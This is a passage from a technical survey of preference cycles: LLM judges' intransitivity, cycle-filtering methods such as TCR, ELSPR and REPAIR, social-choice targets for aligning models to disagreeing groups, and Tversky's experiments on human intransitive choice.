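|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2% | 7% | 14% | 31% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 53% |
| 10% | 9% | 25% | 45% | 78% |

The same judge can thus have a cycle rate of 7 per cent or 31 per cent, depending on how many answers it compares.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), a method that removes cycles during training.

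1. Sample several answers to a prompt from the current policy, and have a judge compare every pair. Draw an arrow from each winner to the loser. A tie gets no arrow.
2. Look for an order that agrees with as many arrows as possible. Finding the best order is slow for large sets, so TCR uses a shortcut. It places unbeaten answers first and answers without a win last. If every remaining answer has both wins and losses, it takes the one with the most wins minus losses, places it next, and repeats.
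3. Delete the arrows that point backwards in this order.
4. Reward each answer with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, rescaled so that the rewards for each prompt average zero and have a standard spread.

In the paper's example, the true order of five answers runs from A (best) to E (worst), and the judge's only mistake is preferring E to B. B and C then have two wins and two losses each, so their win rates are the same. Deleting the mistaken preference gives the five answers rewards of 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3 before rescaling, which restores the full order.

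Even here the shortcut can fail. Once A is in first place, B and C tie on wins minus losses, and if the shortcut picks C before B, it deletes the correct verdict that B beats C. A cycle among only three answers is harder, because each has one win and one loss and nothing in the graph shows which verdict is wrong. If exactly one is wrong, TCR deletes the mistaken verdict one time in three. *Voting with the Graph* acknowledges that the method discriminates poorly with three answers and recommends at least eight.

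The paper also introduces the cycle incidence rate, the share of prompts for which a judge's verdicts contain at least one cycle. On RewardBench 2, a test set with four answers per prompt, the rate ranged from 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Independent errors in 2 or 3 per cent of comparisons would be enough to produce these rates.

But judges make far more mistakes than that. Qwen3-32B, the judge that *Voting with the Graph* used for training, picked the correct answer 85.7 per cent of the time and had a cycle rate of 6.7 per cent. If its mistakes were independent, about a third of the sets would contain a cycle. Ties explain part of the gap, since about 8 per cent of comparisons had no winner. Most of the remaining mistakes probably fit some consistent but wrong ranking, as they would if the judge always favoured longer answers, and TCR cannot detect these.

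The cycle rate also depends on how readily a judge declares a tie, and a judge that called every comparison a tie would have no cycles. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to choose a tie in any case of doubt, its cycle rate fell to 2.3 per cent, but its accuracy also fell, to 76.8 per cent.

### Training results for TCR

The researchers trained two language models with rewards from several methods, five times each. The table shows their scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The figures are averages plus or minus one standard deviation across the five runs.

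| Source of rewards | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 |
| A separate score for each answer | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 1.1 |
| Win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.5 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 | not tested |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

TCR has the highest average for both models, but its lead over win rates is only 1.3 points for the larger model and 0.6 for the smaller one. A standard t-test on the larger difference gives a p-value of about 0.09, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

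HodgeRank provides a useful check on how much these scores vary by chance. It finds the scores whose differences best match the verdicts, counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. When a judge has compared every pair among $n$ answers, the solution is

$$s_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i}{n}.$$

After rescaling, HodgeRank's rewards are identical to those from win rates, apart from any difference in how the two methods count ties. Yet HodgeRank scored 0.9 points higher, which is most of TCR's advantage over win rates. When a set of answers has no cycle, TCR has nothing to delete and gives the same rewards as HodgeRank.

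TCR did better on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Qwen3-14B scored 8.06 ± 0.10 on the first turn with TCR and 7.58 ± 0.11 with win rates. This gap is too large to be chance, but scoring each answer separately, which involves no comparisons and so no cycles, gave 7.93 ± 0.07. On WritingBench, TCR led win rates by 0.12 points with the larger model and trailed by 0.02 with the smaller one.

To test whether TCR deletes the right verdicts, the researchers simulated 8 to 12 answers with a true order and gave each verdict a 10 to 30 per cent chance of being wrong. They found that 85 per cent of the deleted verdicts were errors. This shows that TCR works if a true order exists and errors are independent. The researchers did not check which deletions were correct for a real judge.

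### Filtering a judge's training data

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the data used to train judges. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared answers from 14 language models, and a filter selected which of its verdicts to use for training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Qwen2.5-Max compares each pair of answers twice, swapping their positions. If the same answer wins both times, the pair gets a single arrow. If the verdict changes with the position, the pair gets arrows in both directions, which ELSPR treats as a tie. ELSPR then finds groups in which a chain of arrows leads from every answer to every other. Within each group, it discards the arrows and ranks the answers by their number of wins. It keeps only the original verdicts that agree with the new ranking, about 80 per cent of the data.

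On test sets with seven answers per question, 67.96 per cent of answers judged by Qwen2.5-Max belonged to a group of three or more that were not all tied. For the smaller model, the average was 64.28 per cent after training on all the data and 50.50 per cent after training on the filtered data. Removing a random 20 per cent of the data instead made little difference, so the improvement came from which verdicts were removed rather than from the smaller dataset.

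Agreement with people rose much less, from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent. The human data covers about 650 questions, so a gain of 0.6 points is roughly four questions. Yu and colleagues give no error bars. The gain ranged from zero to 1.2 points depending on the source of the training data.

Some of the fall in cycles may come from reduced position bias. When a verdict changes with the order of the answers, the two versions contradict each other, and the filter can keep at most one. The remaining data contains fewer such contradictions, so a model trained on it may learn to depend less on position. Its verdicts would then produce fewer ties, which under ELSPR's definition usually means fewer cyclic groups.

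### Why the reported rates differ

ELSPR's figure of 68 per cent is about ten times the rates in *Voting with the Graph*, but the two papers measure different things.

| | Voting with the Graph | ELSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | 4 | 7 |
| What a tie adds to the graph | No arrow | Arrows in both directions |
| What the rate counts | Prompts with at least one cycle | Answers in a cyclic group |

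Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that its verdict on the best and worst depends on which it sees first. ELSPR treats that pair as a tie and draws a two-way arrow between them. This links the bottom of the ranking back to the top, so ELSPR counts all seven answers as non-transitive. TCR draws no arrow for the pair and finds no cycle. If the tie were instead between the third and fifth answers, ELSPR would count three of the seven.

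Larger sets of answers also raise the rate of cycles, as the calculation for random errors showed. Counting answers instead of prompts lowers the rate, because a cycle may include only some of a prompt's answers. Ties and the larger sets must therefore account for the gap, along with any differences between the judges and questions.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, show how much ties can contribute to violations of transitivity. They had six small language models compare school texts in both orders, and also counted a change of verdict as a tie. Strict cycles made up 0.0 per cent of triples for every judge, but in 3.6 to 29.3 per cent of triples a judge tied A with B and B with C, yet preferred one of A and C to the other. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, also trace most violations to ties. When they used the judge's own probabilities to settle unclear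 comparisons, the violation rate for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 15.22 to 4.40 per cent.

A pattern of ties like this need not involve any mistake. A judge may be unable to see the small differences between A and B and between B and C but still see the larger one between A and C. Deleting such verdicts as errors would remove accurate information.

Brocai and Becker also provide some of the better evidence that inconsistency reflects noise. Random errors should be most common where the difference between two items is smallest. On texts that teachers had ranked for readability, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96 per cent of the pairs furthest apart, but only 66 per cent of the closest pairs. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) likewise notes that cycles are more common among weaker judges and items of similar quality.

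If inconsistency mainly affects close pairs, removing it may not improve a judge's ranking much. Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in both orders only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, but their final rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' rankings, at 0.68 and 0.69.

### Consistency and human agreement

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures transitivity as the share of randomly chosen sets of five items that contain no cycle. When ten language models compared summaries directly, the share ranged from 82.5 to 96.2 per cent. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, it fell to between 42.6 and 82.3 per cent. The paper suggests that the reasoning may have changed the standard of judgement between comparisons. If so, some of the additional cycles came from changing standards rather than random error.

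They also asked each model the same questions ten times and measured how often its answers matched its own majority answer. More consistent models had fewer cycles on all three tasks they tested. This would be expected if random variation caused many of the cycles, but a comparison between whole models does not identify the cause of any particular cycle.

The same researchers developed REPAIR, a method that ranks items by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons each item has. It then replaces the original labels with those implied by this ranking and adds missing comparisons. To test it, they randomly reversed 10 per cent of human comparisons of summaries. The share of sets without a cycle fell from 98.4 to 87.6 per cent.

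This test should favour the error view, because the researchers added the noise themselves. A Llama-3-8B model trained on the repaired data reached 95.4 per cent transitivity, compared with 91.9 per cent for one trained on the noisy data. Its agreement with people was 70.1 per cent, compared with 70.3 per cent before the repair. Removing the cycles made the judge more consistent without bringing it closer to human judgements, even though random errors had certainly caused many of those cycles. The test used only 200 examples, so it could have missed a small improvement.

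### Separating random errors from stable cycles

TCR, ELSPR and REPAIR all assume that the answers have a single true order. Each finds a ranking and removes or replaces the judgements that contradict it, so cycles become rarer whether or not they were mistakes. A fall in the cycle rate therefore cannot show that the removed or replaced judgements were wrong.

Both filtering papers acknowledge that some cycles may be genuine. Yu and colleagues give the example of a judge who prefers whichever answer is better on two of three qualities (rigour, vividness and richness). This rule can produce a stable cycle, as with the lotteries described earlier, and ELSPR would filter it as it would a random error. *Voting with the Graph* makes its theory conditional on genuine cycles not being widespread, so its claim that cycles are mainly errors is partly an assumption.

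Filtering did not reduce the trained models' agreement with people, which is some evidence that the removed judgements contained little useful information. But the human data used to test ELSPR has only two answers per question, and a cycle needs at least three, so the test cannot show whether the filter deleted cycles that people would endorse.

Repeating the comparisons would be a more direct test. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A researcher would set those verdicts aside, since they prompted the test, and ask each question another 100 times. If the cycle came from random error around the order A, B, C, the judge should now prefer A to C in most repetitions. If it still prefers C to A in 70 of them, and the other two preferences also hold, the cycle is stable. Psychologists study people with similar repeated choices. Even with 100 repetitions, each measured preference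 rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The judge's answers also have to be able to vary between repetitions. Yu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. At that setting, a model gives nearly the same response to the same prompt every time, so most of ELSPR's cycles would probably reappear. To find out whether the cycles reflect a settled preference, researchers would need to vary the wording of the questions as well as the order of the answers.

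None of the three filtering papers checks whether individual cycles persist when the same comparisons are repeated. *Voting with the Graph* relies on its simulation, ELSPR compares each pair once in each order, and *Aligning with Logic* uses its repeated answers only to calculate overall self-agreement.

The closest available test is in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, which collected repeated comparisons from seven models on four tasks. It rejected the hypothesis of independent noise around one ranking in nearly every case, and the result held with the question wording and option order fixed. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

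However, the study tested strong stochastic transitivity, which a judge can violate without a cycle. A judge that prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time, B to C 80 per cent and A to C 75 per cent fails the test but still ranks the answers A, B, C. Noise that varies from pair to pair could produce these figures. The result is evidence against the simplest error model, in which every comparison has the same kind of independent noise, but it does not show how many cycles are stable.

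A stable inconsistency can also be a mistake. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 14B which of two American cities had more people, a question with a correct answer, the model seemed to draw on several rankings. Some placed Denver third among 50 cities, while the most common placed it 41st. This inconsistency would persist if the question were repeated, but a developer would still want to correct it.

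Asking more raters is the group equivalent of repeating a question to one person. In the 40/35/25 population, a larger sample would only make the majority cycle clearer. Given those three majority verdicts, TCR would delete one. TCR does not use the size of each majority, so it could even discard the preference for B over C, which 75 per cent of people share.

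## The case for aligning to groups of people who disagree

If the last 25 per cent of raters in the 40/35/25 population rank the answers C, B, A, there is no cycle to represent or filter. The policy that maximises Bradley-Terry scores still always gives B, and so does the Nash policy, so 65 per cent of raters never get their favourite answer. Some researchers think this disagreement matters more than cycles do, and that developers should decide openly how to treat people whose preferences are not followed.

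An average win rate can hide groups of raters who disagree. If a policy wins 60 per cent of comparisons, every rater may prefer its answers on 60 per cent of prompts, or 60 per cent of raters may prefer its answers on every prompt while the other 40 per cent never do.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that when raters really disagree, fitting a reward model amounts to applying a voting rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise treats differences between people as part of what the model should learn.

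### What pooling does to a minority

Write $\eta_u$ for group $u$'s share of the raters and $P_u$ for the preference probabilities within that group. The pooled data follow the weighted average

$$P(y \succ y') = \sum_u \eta_u\, P_u(y \succ y').$$

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) study a single reward model fitted to such a mixture. They define a group's alignment gap as how much worse the resulting policy scores on that group's own reward function than a policy trained for that group alone. They prove a lower bound on this gap. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and falls as its share of the population grows.

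The paper presents this as an impossibility result for training with a single reward, but the difficulty is more general. If two groups have different ideal policies, any single policy, including one trained by the paper's own method, leaves a gap for at least one of them. The bound also requires that the group differ from some other group by more than any third group does, so it would not apply to a group whose views lie between two extremes.

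A single reward does not always favour the largest group. Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count, which, as Halpern and colleagues point out, ranks compromises above answers that some people love and others hate. In the 40/35/25 population, B wins the Borda count although 35 per cent rank it first, compared with 40 per cent for A. Only 25 per cent rank B last, compared with 35 per cent for A and 40 per cent for C. Critics of the rule complain that it produces bland answers.

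Many developers replace the judgements on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. This changes the voting rule, because answers are then ranked by how many majority votes they win. A, B and C win one each, so all three would tie.

### Four other targets

The max-min target is the policy that does best for whichever group it serves worst. With a reward function $r_u$ for each group and the usual penalty for leaving the reference model $\mu$, it is

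$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r_u(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

According to *MPO* (2025), max-min corresponds to training on a weighted average of the groups' rewards with the least favourable weights. Chakraborty and colleagues find the reward functions using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning feedback to groups and refitting a reward model for each group.

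Suppose each group in the 40/35/25 population gives its favourite answer 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0. Without the penalty, the three groups' average rewards always add up to 3, so the worst-off group can get at most 1. The only policy that achieves this gives each answer a third of the time. Group sizes don't affect this result, so a group of 1 per cent would count as much as a group of 98 per cent.

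Max-min also needs rewards that are comparable between groups, and comparisons within each group cannot provide them. Adding one point to every score in the 40 per cent group leaves all its Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. But the group now looks better off than the others, and the max-min policy becomes one third B, two thirds C and no A. The developer has to set a common zero and scale by some convention, and the choice of convention can affect which groups the policy serves.

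Under the proportional target, each answer appears as often as people favour it:

$$\pi(y_k) = w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of raters whose favourite is $y_k$. Picking a rater at random and giving that person's favourite would produce the same policy. It requires everyone's top choice but no reward scale, and it ignores what people think of the remaining answers.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses "distributional pluralism" for the aim of reproducing how common different responses are in a population. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers try to train models to do this. One that does combines the outputs of separate language models for different communities, weighted by population. This method assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

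A tailored policy maximises each user's own reward:

$$\max_{\pi_i} \; \sum_y \pi_i(y)\, r_i(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \mu).$$

This requires information about the person asking. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalised reward models and other methods that adapt to a user or group from little context. One approach, PAL, builds on ideal-point models from political science, in which people and options are points in the same space and people prefer the options nearest to them. A few comparisons can then locate a new user. In the 40/35/25 population, anyone who prefers B to A belongs to the 35 per cent group, and a comparison of A with C separates the other two. One or two questions are enough if the developer already knows the groups and the user answers without error.

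A developer who doesn't know the user can offer several answers and let the user choose. If a policy supplies $k$ answers drawn independently, the target is

$$\max_\pi \min_{y'} \; P(\text{best of } k \text{ answers from } \pi \succeq y').$$

The symbol $\succeq$ means that the user likes the best of the $k$ answers at least as much as the rival $y'$. Finding this policy requires data on choices among more than two answers, because pairwise probabilities don't determine how often one answer beats several others at once.

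The table compares the targets on the 40/35/25 population without a penalty. Its last column shows how often the worst-served group gets its favourite.

| Target | A / B / C | Raters who get their favourite | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley-Terry score | 0 / 100 / 0 | 35% | 0% |
| Nash policy | 50 / 20 / 30 | 34.5% | 20% |
| Proportional | 40 / 35 / 25 | 34.5% | 25% |
| Max-min | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33% | 33% |
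| Two answers to choose from | 38 / 34 / 28 for each answer | 56% | 48% |
| Tailored | 40 / 35 / 25 overall | 100% | 100% |

The proportional and tailored policies give any one answer at the same overall rate, but only the tailored policy matches each answer to the people who want it. Under the proportional policy, C's supporters get C only a quarter of the time. Always giving A would please 40 per cent of raters, more than the proportional policy does. The argument for proportionality therefore has to rest on fairness between groups rather than on satisfying more people.

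### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues try to approximate the proportional target from pairwise comparisons, without group labels. They use "group" to mean the people who share a favourite answer to one prompt, so membership can change with the prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues use it to mean lasting subpopulations, for example by age or ethnicity.

Kim and colleagues want the policy to satisfy four axioms, or conditions. They take monotonicity and Pareto efficiency from social-choice theory and add two of their own:

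- Monotonicity: if some raters move an answer up their rankings and change nothing else, the policy does not give it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if every rater ranks one answer above another, the policy gives the higher-ranked answer at least as often.
- Population-proportional alignment: $\pi(y_k) \geq \alpha\, w_k$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number that may depend on the population. Exact proportionality means $\alpha = 1$.
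- Population-bounded manipulability: a group with share $w$ that misreports its preferences cannot raise its favourite's probability above $\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. Only a group that includes everyone could make its favourite certain.

Maximising Bradley-Terry scores fails both population axioms. In one example, 30 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 45 per cent rank them B, A, C, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. A has the highest average win rate against the other two. If B's supporters pretend to rank A last, B takes the lead and the policy always gives B. The Nash policy also fails both axioms. It gives no weight to even a 49 per cent minority, as in the 51–49 case described earlier.

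Picking a rater at random and giving their favourite answer satisfies all four axioms, but pairwise data may not show what people's favourites are. Kim and colleagues describe two populations. In the first, a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, A, C, and a third C, A, B. In the second, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third C, B, A. In both, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. Yet B is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second.

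The algorithm therefore works with upper bounds. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to B and A to C, so A's supporters cannot outnumber the people on A's side of either comparison. In general,

$$w_i \leq u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

The policy gives each answer in proportion to its bound:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the 40/35/25 population, A's worst result is 40 per cent, against C. B's is 35 per cent, against A, and C's is 25 per cent, against B. These results are upper bounds on the groups' true shares. Since the bounds and the true shares both add up to 100 per cent, each share must equal its bound, so the algorithm recovers the groups exactly.

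It succeeds because of the cycle. Each bound is 1 minus the preference probability on one link of the cycle. As noted earlier, those probabilities add up to 2, the most that is possible when raters are consistent, so the three bounds add up to exactly 1. In the variant without a cycle, the bounds for A, B and C are 40, 60 and 25 per cent, and the policy gives them 32, 48 and 20 per cent of the time. B's share is too large because many people rank it second.

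Each favourite appears at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ times as often as exact proportionality requires. In the variant, this factor is 0.8. Developers can calculate it from the pairwise data, so they know how much the policy might under-represent a group. When Kim and colleagues simulated 1,000 raters with 20 answers, the factor averaged about 0.34.

No algorithm that uses only pairwise data can guarantee a factor above $2/M$ for every population with $M$ answers. If half of the raters rank an answer first and the other half rank it last, every comparison may split 50–50, which leaves no basis in the data for favouring any answer. A policy that treats 20 answers equally gives this one 5 per cent of the time, although half the population ranks it first.

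The same bounds limit manipulation. A group with share $w$ cannot push its favourite above $(1 + w)/2$, which is 62.5 per cent for a group of 25 per cent. This limit is generally loose, but in the 40/35/25 population no group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

A developer can also move gradually from proportionality towards majority rule by multiplying each bound by $e^{\beta u_i}$ before rescaling, where $\beta$ is separate from the weight of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 10$, the example's shares become about 60, 32 and 8 per cent, and as $\beta$ grows further, A's share approaches 100 per cent. No rule can fully satisfy both aims, because majority rule requires an answer that beats all others to appear every time, which would exclude the minority favourites that proportionality requires to appear sometimes.

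### Offering several answers

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how well one policy can serve everybody if users choose among several of its answers. Their main theorem states that for every $k$ there is a policy whose $k$ independent answers satisfy

$$P(\text{best of } k \text{ answers} \succeq y') \geq \frac{k}{k+1}$$

for every rival answer $y'$. Two answers guarantee two thirds, four guarantee 80 per cent, and nine guarantee 90 per cent. With a single answer the guarantee is one half, as for the Nash policy.

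The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players. Each player gives one answer, and a player wins if a random user strictly prefers their answer to all the others. When all players use the same policy, they have the same chance of winning, and since at most one can win, that chance is at most $1/(k+1)$. In an equilibrium where all players use the same policy, no player can do better by switching. A rival policy therefore beats the other $k$ players' answers at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

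No method can guarantee more in general. Suppose users rank a very large number of answers in completely random order. However a policy chooses its $k$ answers, some answer is almost never among them, and a user has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of preferring that answer to all $k$ offered.

For two answers and the 40/35/25 population, the equilibrium gives A, B and C about 38, 34 and 28 per cent of the time. (The three-player equilibrium described earlier has different shares because players who give the same answer there split the win, while here neither wins.) The two answers match or beat any rival at least 82 per cent of the time. Drawing twice from the Nash policy guarantees only 74 per cent, because it rarely offers B. Choosing the two answers jointly so that they always differ could reach about 89 per cent, but Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because standard training produces models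 that give one answer at a time.

Sampling more responses from a Nash policy may not help at all. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the policy gives only the majority's answer, so extra samples just repeat it.

The guarantee applies when several answers are compared with a single rival answer. If the rival draws $\ell$ answers independently, the best general guarantee falls to $k/(k+\ell)$, or one half when both sides offer the same number. The guarantee may also do nothing for small minorities. If 75 per cent of users prefer A to B, three copies of A meet the guarantee for three answers. The equilibrium policy does more for the minority by giving B about 41 per cent of the time, but the theorem doesn't require this.

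A policy designed to produce many answers may do poorly when the user wants only one. If it meets the guarantee for nine answers but the user reads only the first, the guarantee drops to 10 per cent. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that users may not want to read many answers and that an automatic selector would make mistakes. They have not yet tested the method on language models.

### Unknown groups, poor answers and mistaken users

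Pooled comparisons leave out some information about groups, as the two populations with identical pairwise data show. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not recover this information, but recording which comparisons came from the same person would help. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the population with two rankings, but only half do in the population with three. Two comparisons from each rater would therefore be enough to tell the populations apart, if raters made few errors.

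Even with perfect pairwise data, the proportional algorithm's results depend on which answers are in the set. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that adding copies can change Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of A to the 40/35/25 example, and raters split evenly between the two versions. A then has the highest average win rate, so the policy that maximises scores switches from B to A. The proportional algorithm assigns each version a bound of 40 per cent, so A's combined share rises from 40 to 57 per cent. With ten versions, that share would reach 87 per cent. The Nash policy would still give some version of A half the time.

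Poor answers cause a similar problem. Pareto efficiency offers some protection, because the algorithm never gives an answer that every rater ranks below some other answer. But suppose the set contains 100 poor answers as well as A, B and C, and raters mistakenly prefer each poor answer in 2 per cent of its comparisons with A, B or C. The poor answers' bounds add up to 200 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the good ones, so the policy would give a poor answer two thirds of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 10 cuts this to about 6 per cent, but the difference goes only to A and B. C stays at about 8 per cent, although it is the favourite of 25 per cent of raters.

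People may also sincerely prefer an answer that is false or harmful, and a proportional policy would give that answer as often as people prefer it. *Position* (2026), a case for aligning AI to people's aspirations and not their flaws, accepts the objection to a single target but argues that a non-negotiable floor should take priority over representing everybody. Developers could exclude answers below the floor and apply any of the targets to the rest. The paper concedes that this would rule out a vast range of preferences people actually hold. The floor would also be a single standard for everyone, so people who disagree about where to set it would still have to decide whose judgement should count.

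Tailoring a model to one person raises the same difficulty. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds may prefer answers that say so, and a reward model fitted to that person's choices will learn to score those answers highly. Developers could try to tailor only tone, detail and value judgements while holding facts fixed, but a comparison records only which answer the user chose, and that choice could reflect a value, a taste for short answers or a false belief. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* calls for methods that steer a model to particular preferences to show how faithfully the model follows them. A model that agreed with all of a user's mistakes could pass that test, so developers would need to check accuracy separately.

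## Whether human preferences contain cycles

General preference models are worth their extra complexity if people's preferences form cycles, and filtering makes more sense if they don't. Psychologists have looked for cycles in individuals' preferences since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles. Few have studied preferences between language model answers, so most of the evidence is indirect.

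### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment is in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He wanted to know whether he could deliberately produce reliable cycles, not whether people's preferences are usually transitive. He began with a rule that would produce cycles, which psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder. For example, an employer might choose the more intelligent candidate, but ignore differences of up to 3 IQ points because the scores are imprecise, and then choose the more experienced one. If three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and the lower scorers have more experience, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but prefers the third to the first because their scores differ by 4 points.

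Tversky designed five gambles to tempt people into using it.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed each gamble's prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when comparing a and e, the gambles at either end of the series.

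Eighteen Harvard students attended a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. In each of five weekly sessions, they compared all ten pairs four times, giving 20 choices per pair from each person. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier choices. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and the violations were statistically significant by Tversky's test for five of them.

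How often cycles appeared depended on the exact gambles. When 36 other students took a short version of the test, 13 showed the pattern with the original set, 6 when Tversky widened the gaps between the chances of winning, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

Tversky's second experiment is closer to comparing model answers, because the options differed on several qualities. Students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected people who seemed likely to form cycles (15 out of 36) and tailored the applicants' scores to each person's earlier choices. About 31 per cent of triples were intransitive, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected from chance variation under weak stochastic transitivity.

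One student who saw the cycles in his own choices said he must have made a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule behind them, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices". A filter that treats cycles as errors would have deleted choices he was defending by the end of the interview.

### One person with several rankings

Tversky's students may have violated weak stochastic transitivity because their rankings changed over the five weeks of the experiment, not because they had circular preferences. Suppose that his first participant switched between the rankings abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd, using each a fifth of the time. He would then prefer a to b four-fifths of the time, and likewise b to c, c to d, d to e and e to a, which violates weak stochastic transitivity even though each ranking is transitive.

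| Choice | First participant | Mixture of five rankings |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75% | 80% |
| b over c | 85% | 80% |
| c over d | 80% | 80% |
| d over e | 85% | 80% |
| a over c | 70% | 60% |
| b over d | 65% | 60% |
| c over e | 60% | 60% |
| a over d | 45% | 40% |
| b over e | 40% | 40% |
| a over e | 15% | 20% |

No figure differs by more than 10 percentage points, about one standard error for 20 choices. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether this participant had one circular preference or several consistent rankings.

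The mixture is less convincing as psychology. Someone whose appetite for risk varied from day to day would have a favourite gamble each day and like the others less the further they were from it in risk, in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that rankings of this kind cannot produce a majority cycle when mixed in any proportions. Three of the five rankings in the table are not of this kind. For example, eabcd puts the safest gamble first and the riskiest second. Explaining the cycle by changing preferences therefore requires some odd rankings, whereas Tversky predicted the pattern in advance.

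### The reanalysis of Tversky's data

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed data from Tversky's experiment and more than 20 other studies. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities. When someone's choices violate them, the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what the condition allows, which makes the usual chi-square test invalid. Iverson and Falmagne had already corrected for this in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant. Over the following decades, more than 600 publications cited Tversky, but fewer than 25 cited the correction.

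Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle inequality, their test for a mixture of consistent rankings. For gambles a, d and e, it limits $P(a \succ d) + P(d \succ e) - P(a \succ e)$ to at most 1. The first participant's total is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, slightly above the limit, but a test of all the inequalities together gives a p-value of 0.34, so chance could easily explain it. The third participant's total is 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35. He always chose d over e and chose a over d 60 per cent of the time, so under any mixture of consistent rankings he should have chosen a over e at least 60 per cent of the time, but he did so in only 25 per cent of trials. He is the only one of the eight participants whose violation is statistically significant (p = 0.01).

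How easily chance could explain that one result depends partly on how many people are counted. Tversky argued, correctly, that selecting participants in advance has no bearing on whether a particular person has a cycle, but he screened 18 people. If all 18 were consistent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.01 or lower would be as high as 17 per cent.

Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 datasets that pooled the choices of many people. Four violated the inequalities significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But pooled data cannot rule out cycles in individuals' preferences. If half the participants preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half had the opposite preferences, every pair would split 50–50 and the test would find no violation.

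Regenwetter and colleagues ran an experiment that avoided both pooling and screening. Eighteen students chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only 2 of the 54 results violated the inequalities significantly. The researchers note that chance alone could produce that many.

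But both violations came from the same person, on the two sets with cash prizes, and both had p-values below 0.01. If the two results were independent, the chance of this happening to anyone in a group of 18 consistent people would be less than 1 in 500. This person may have had circular preferences, or may have had no preference between some of the gambles, which could also produce violations because the experiment did not allow ties and the test assumes a strict ranking.

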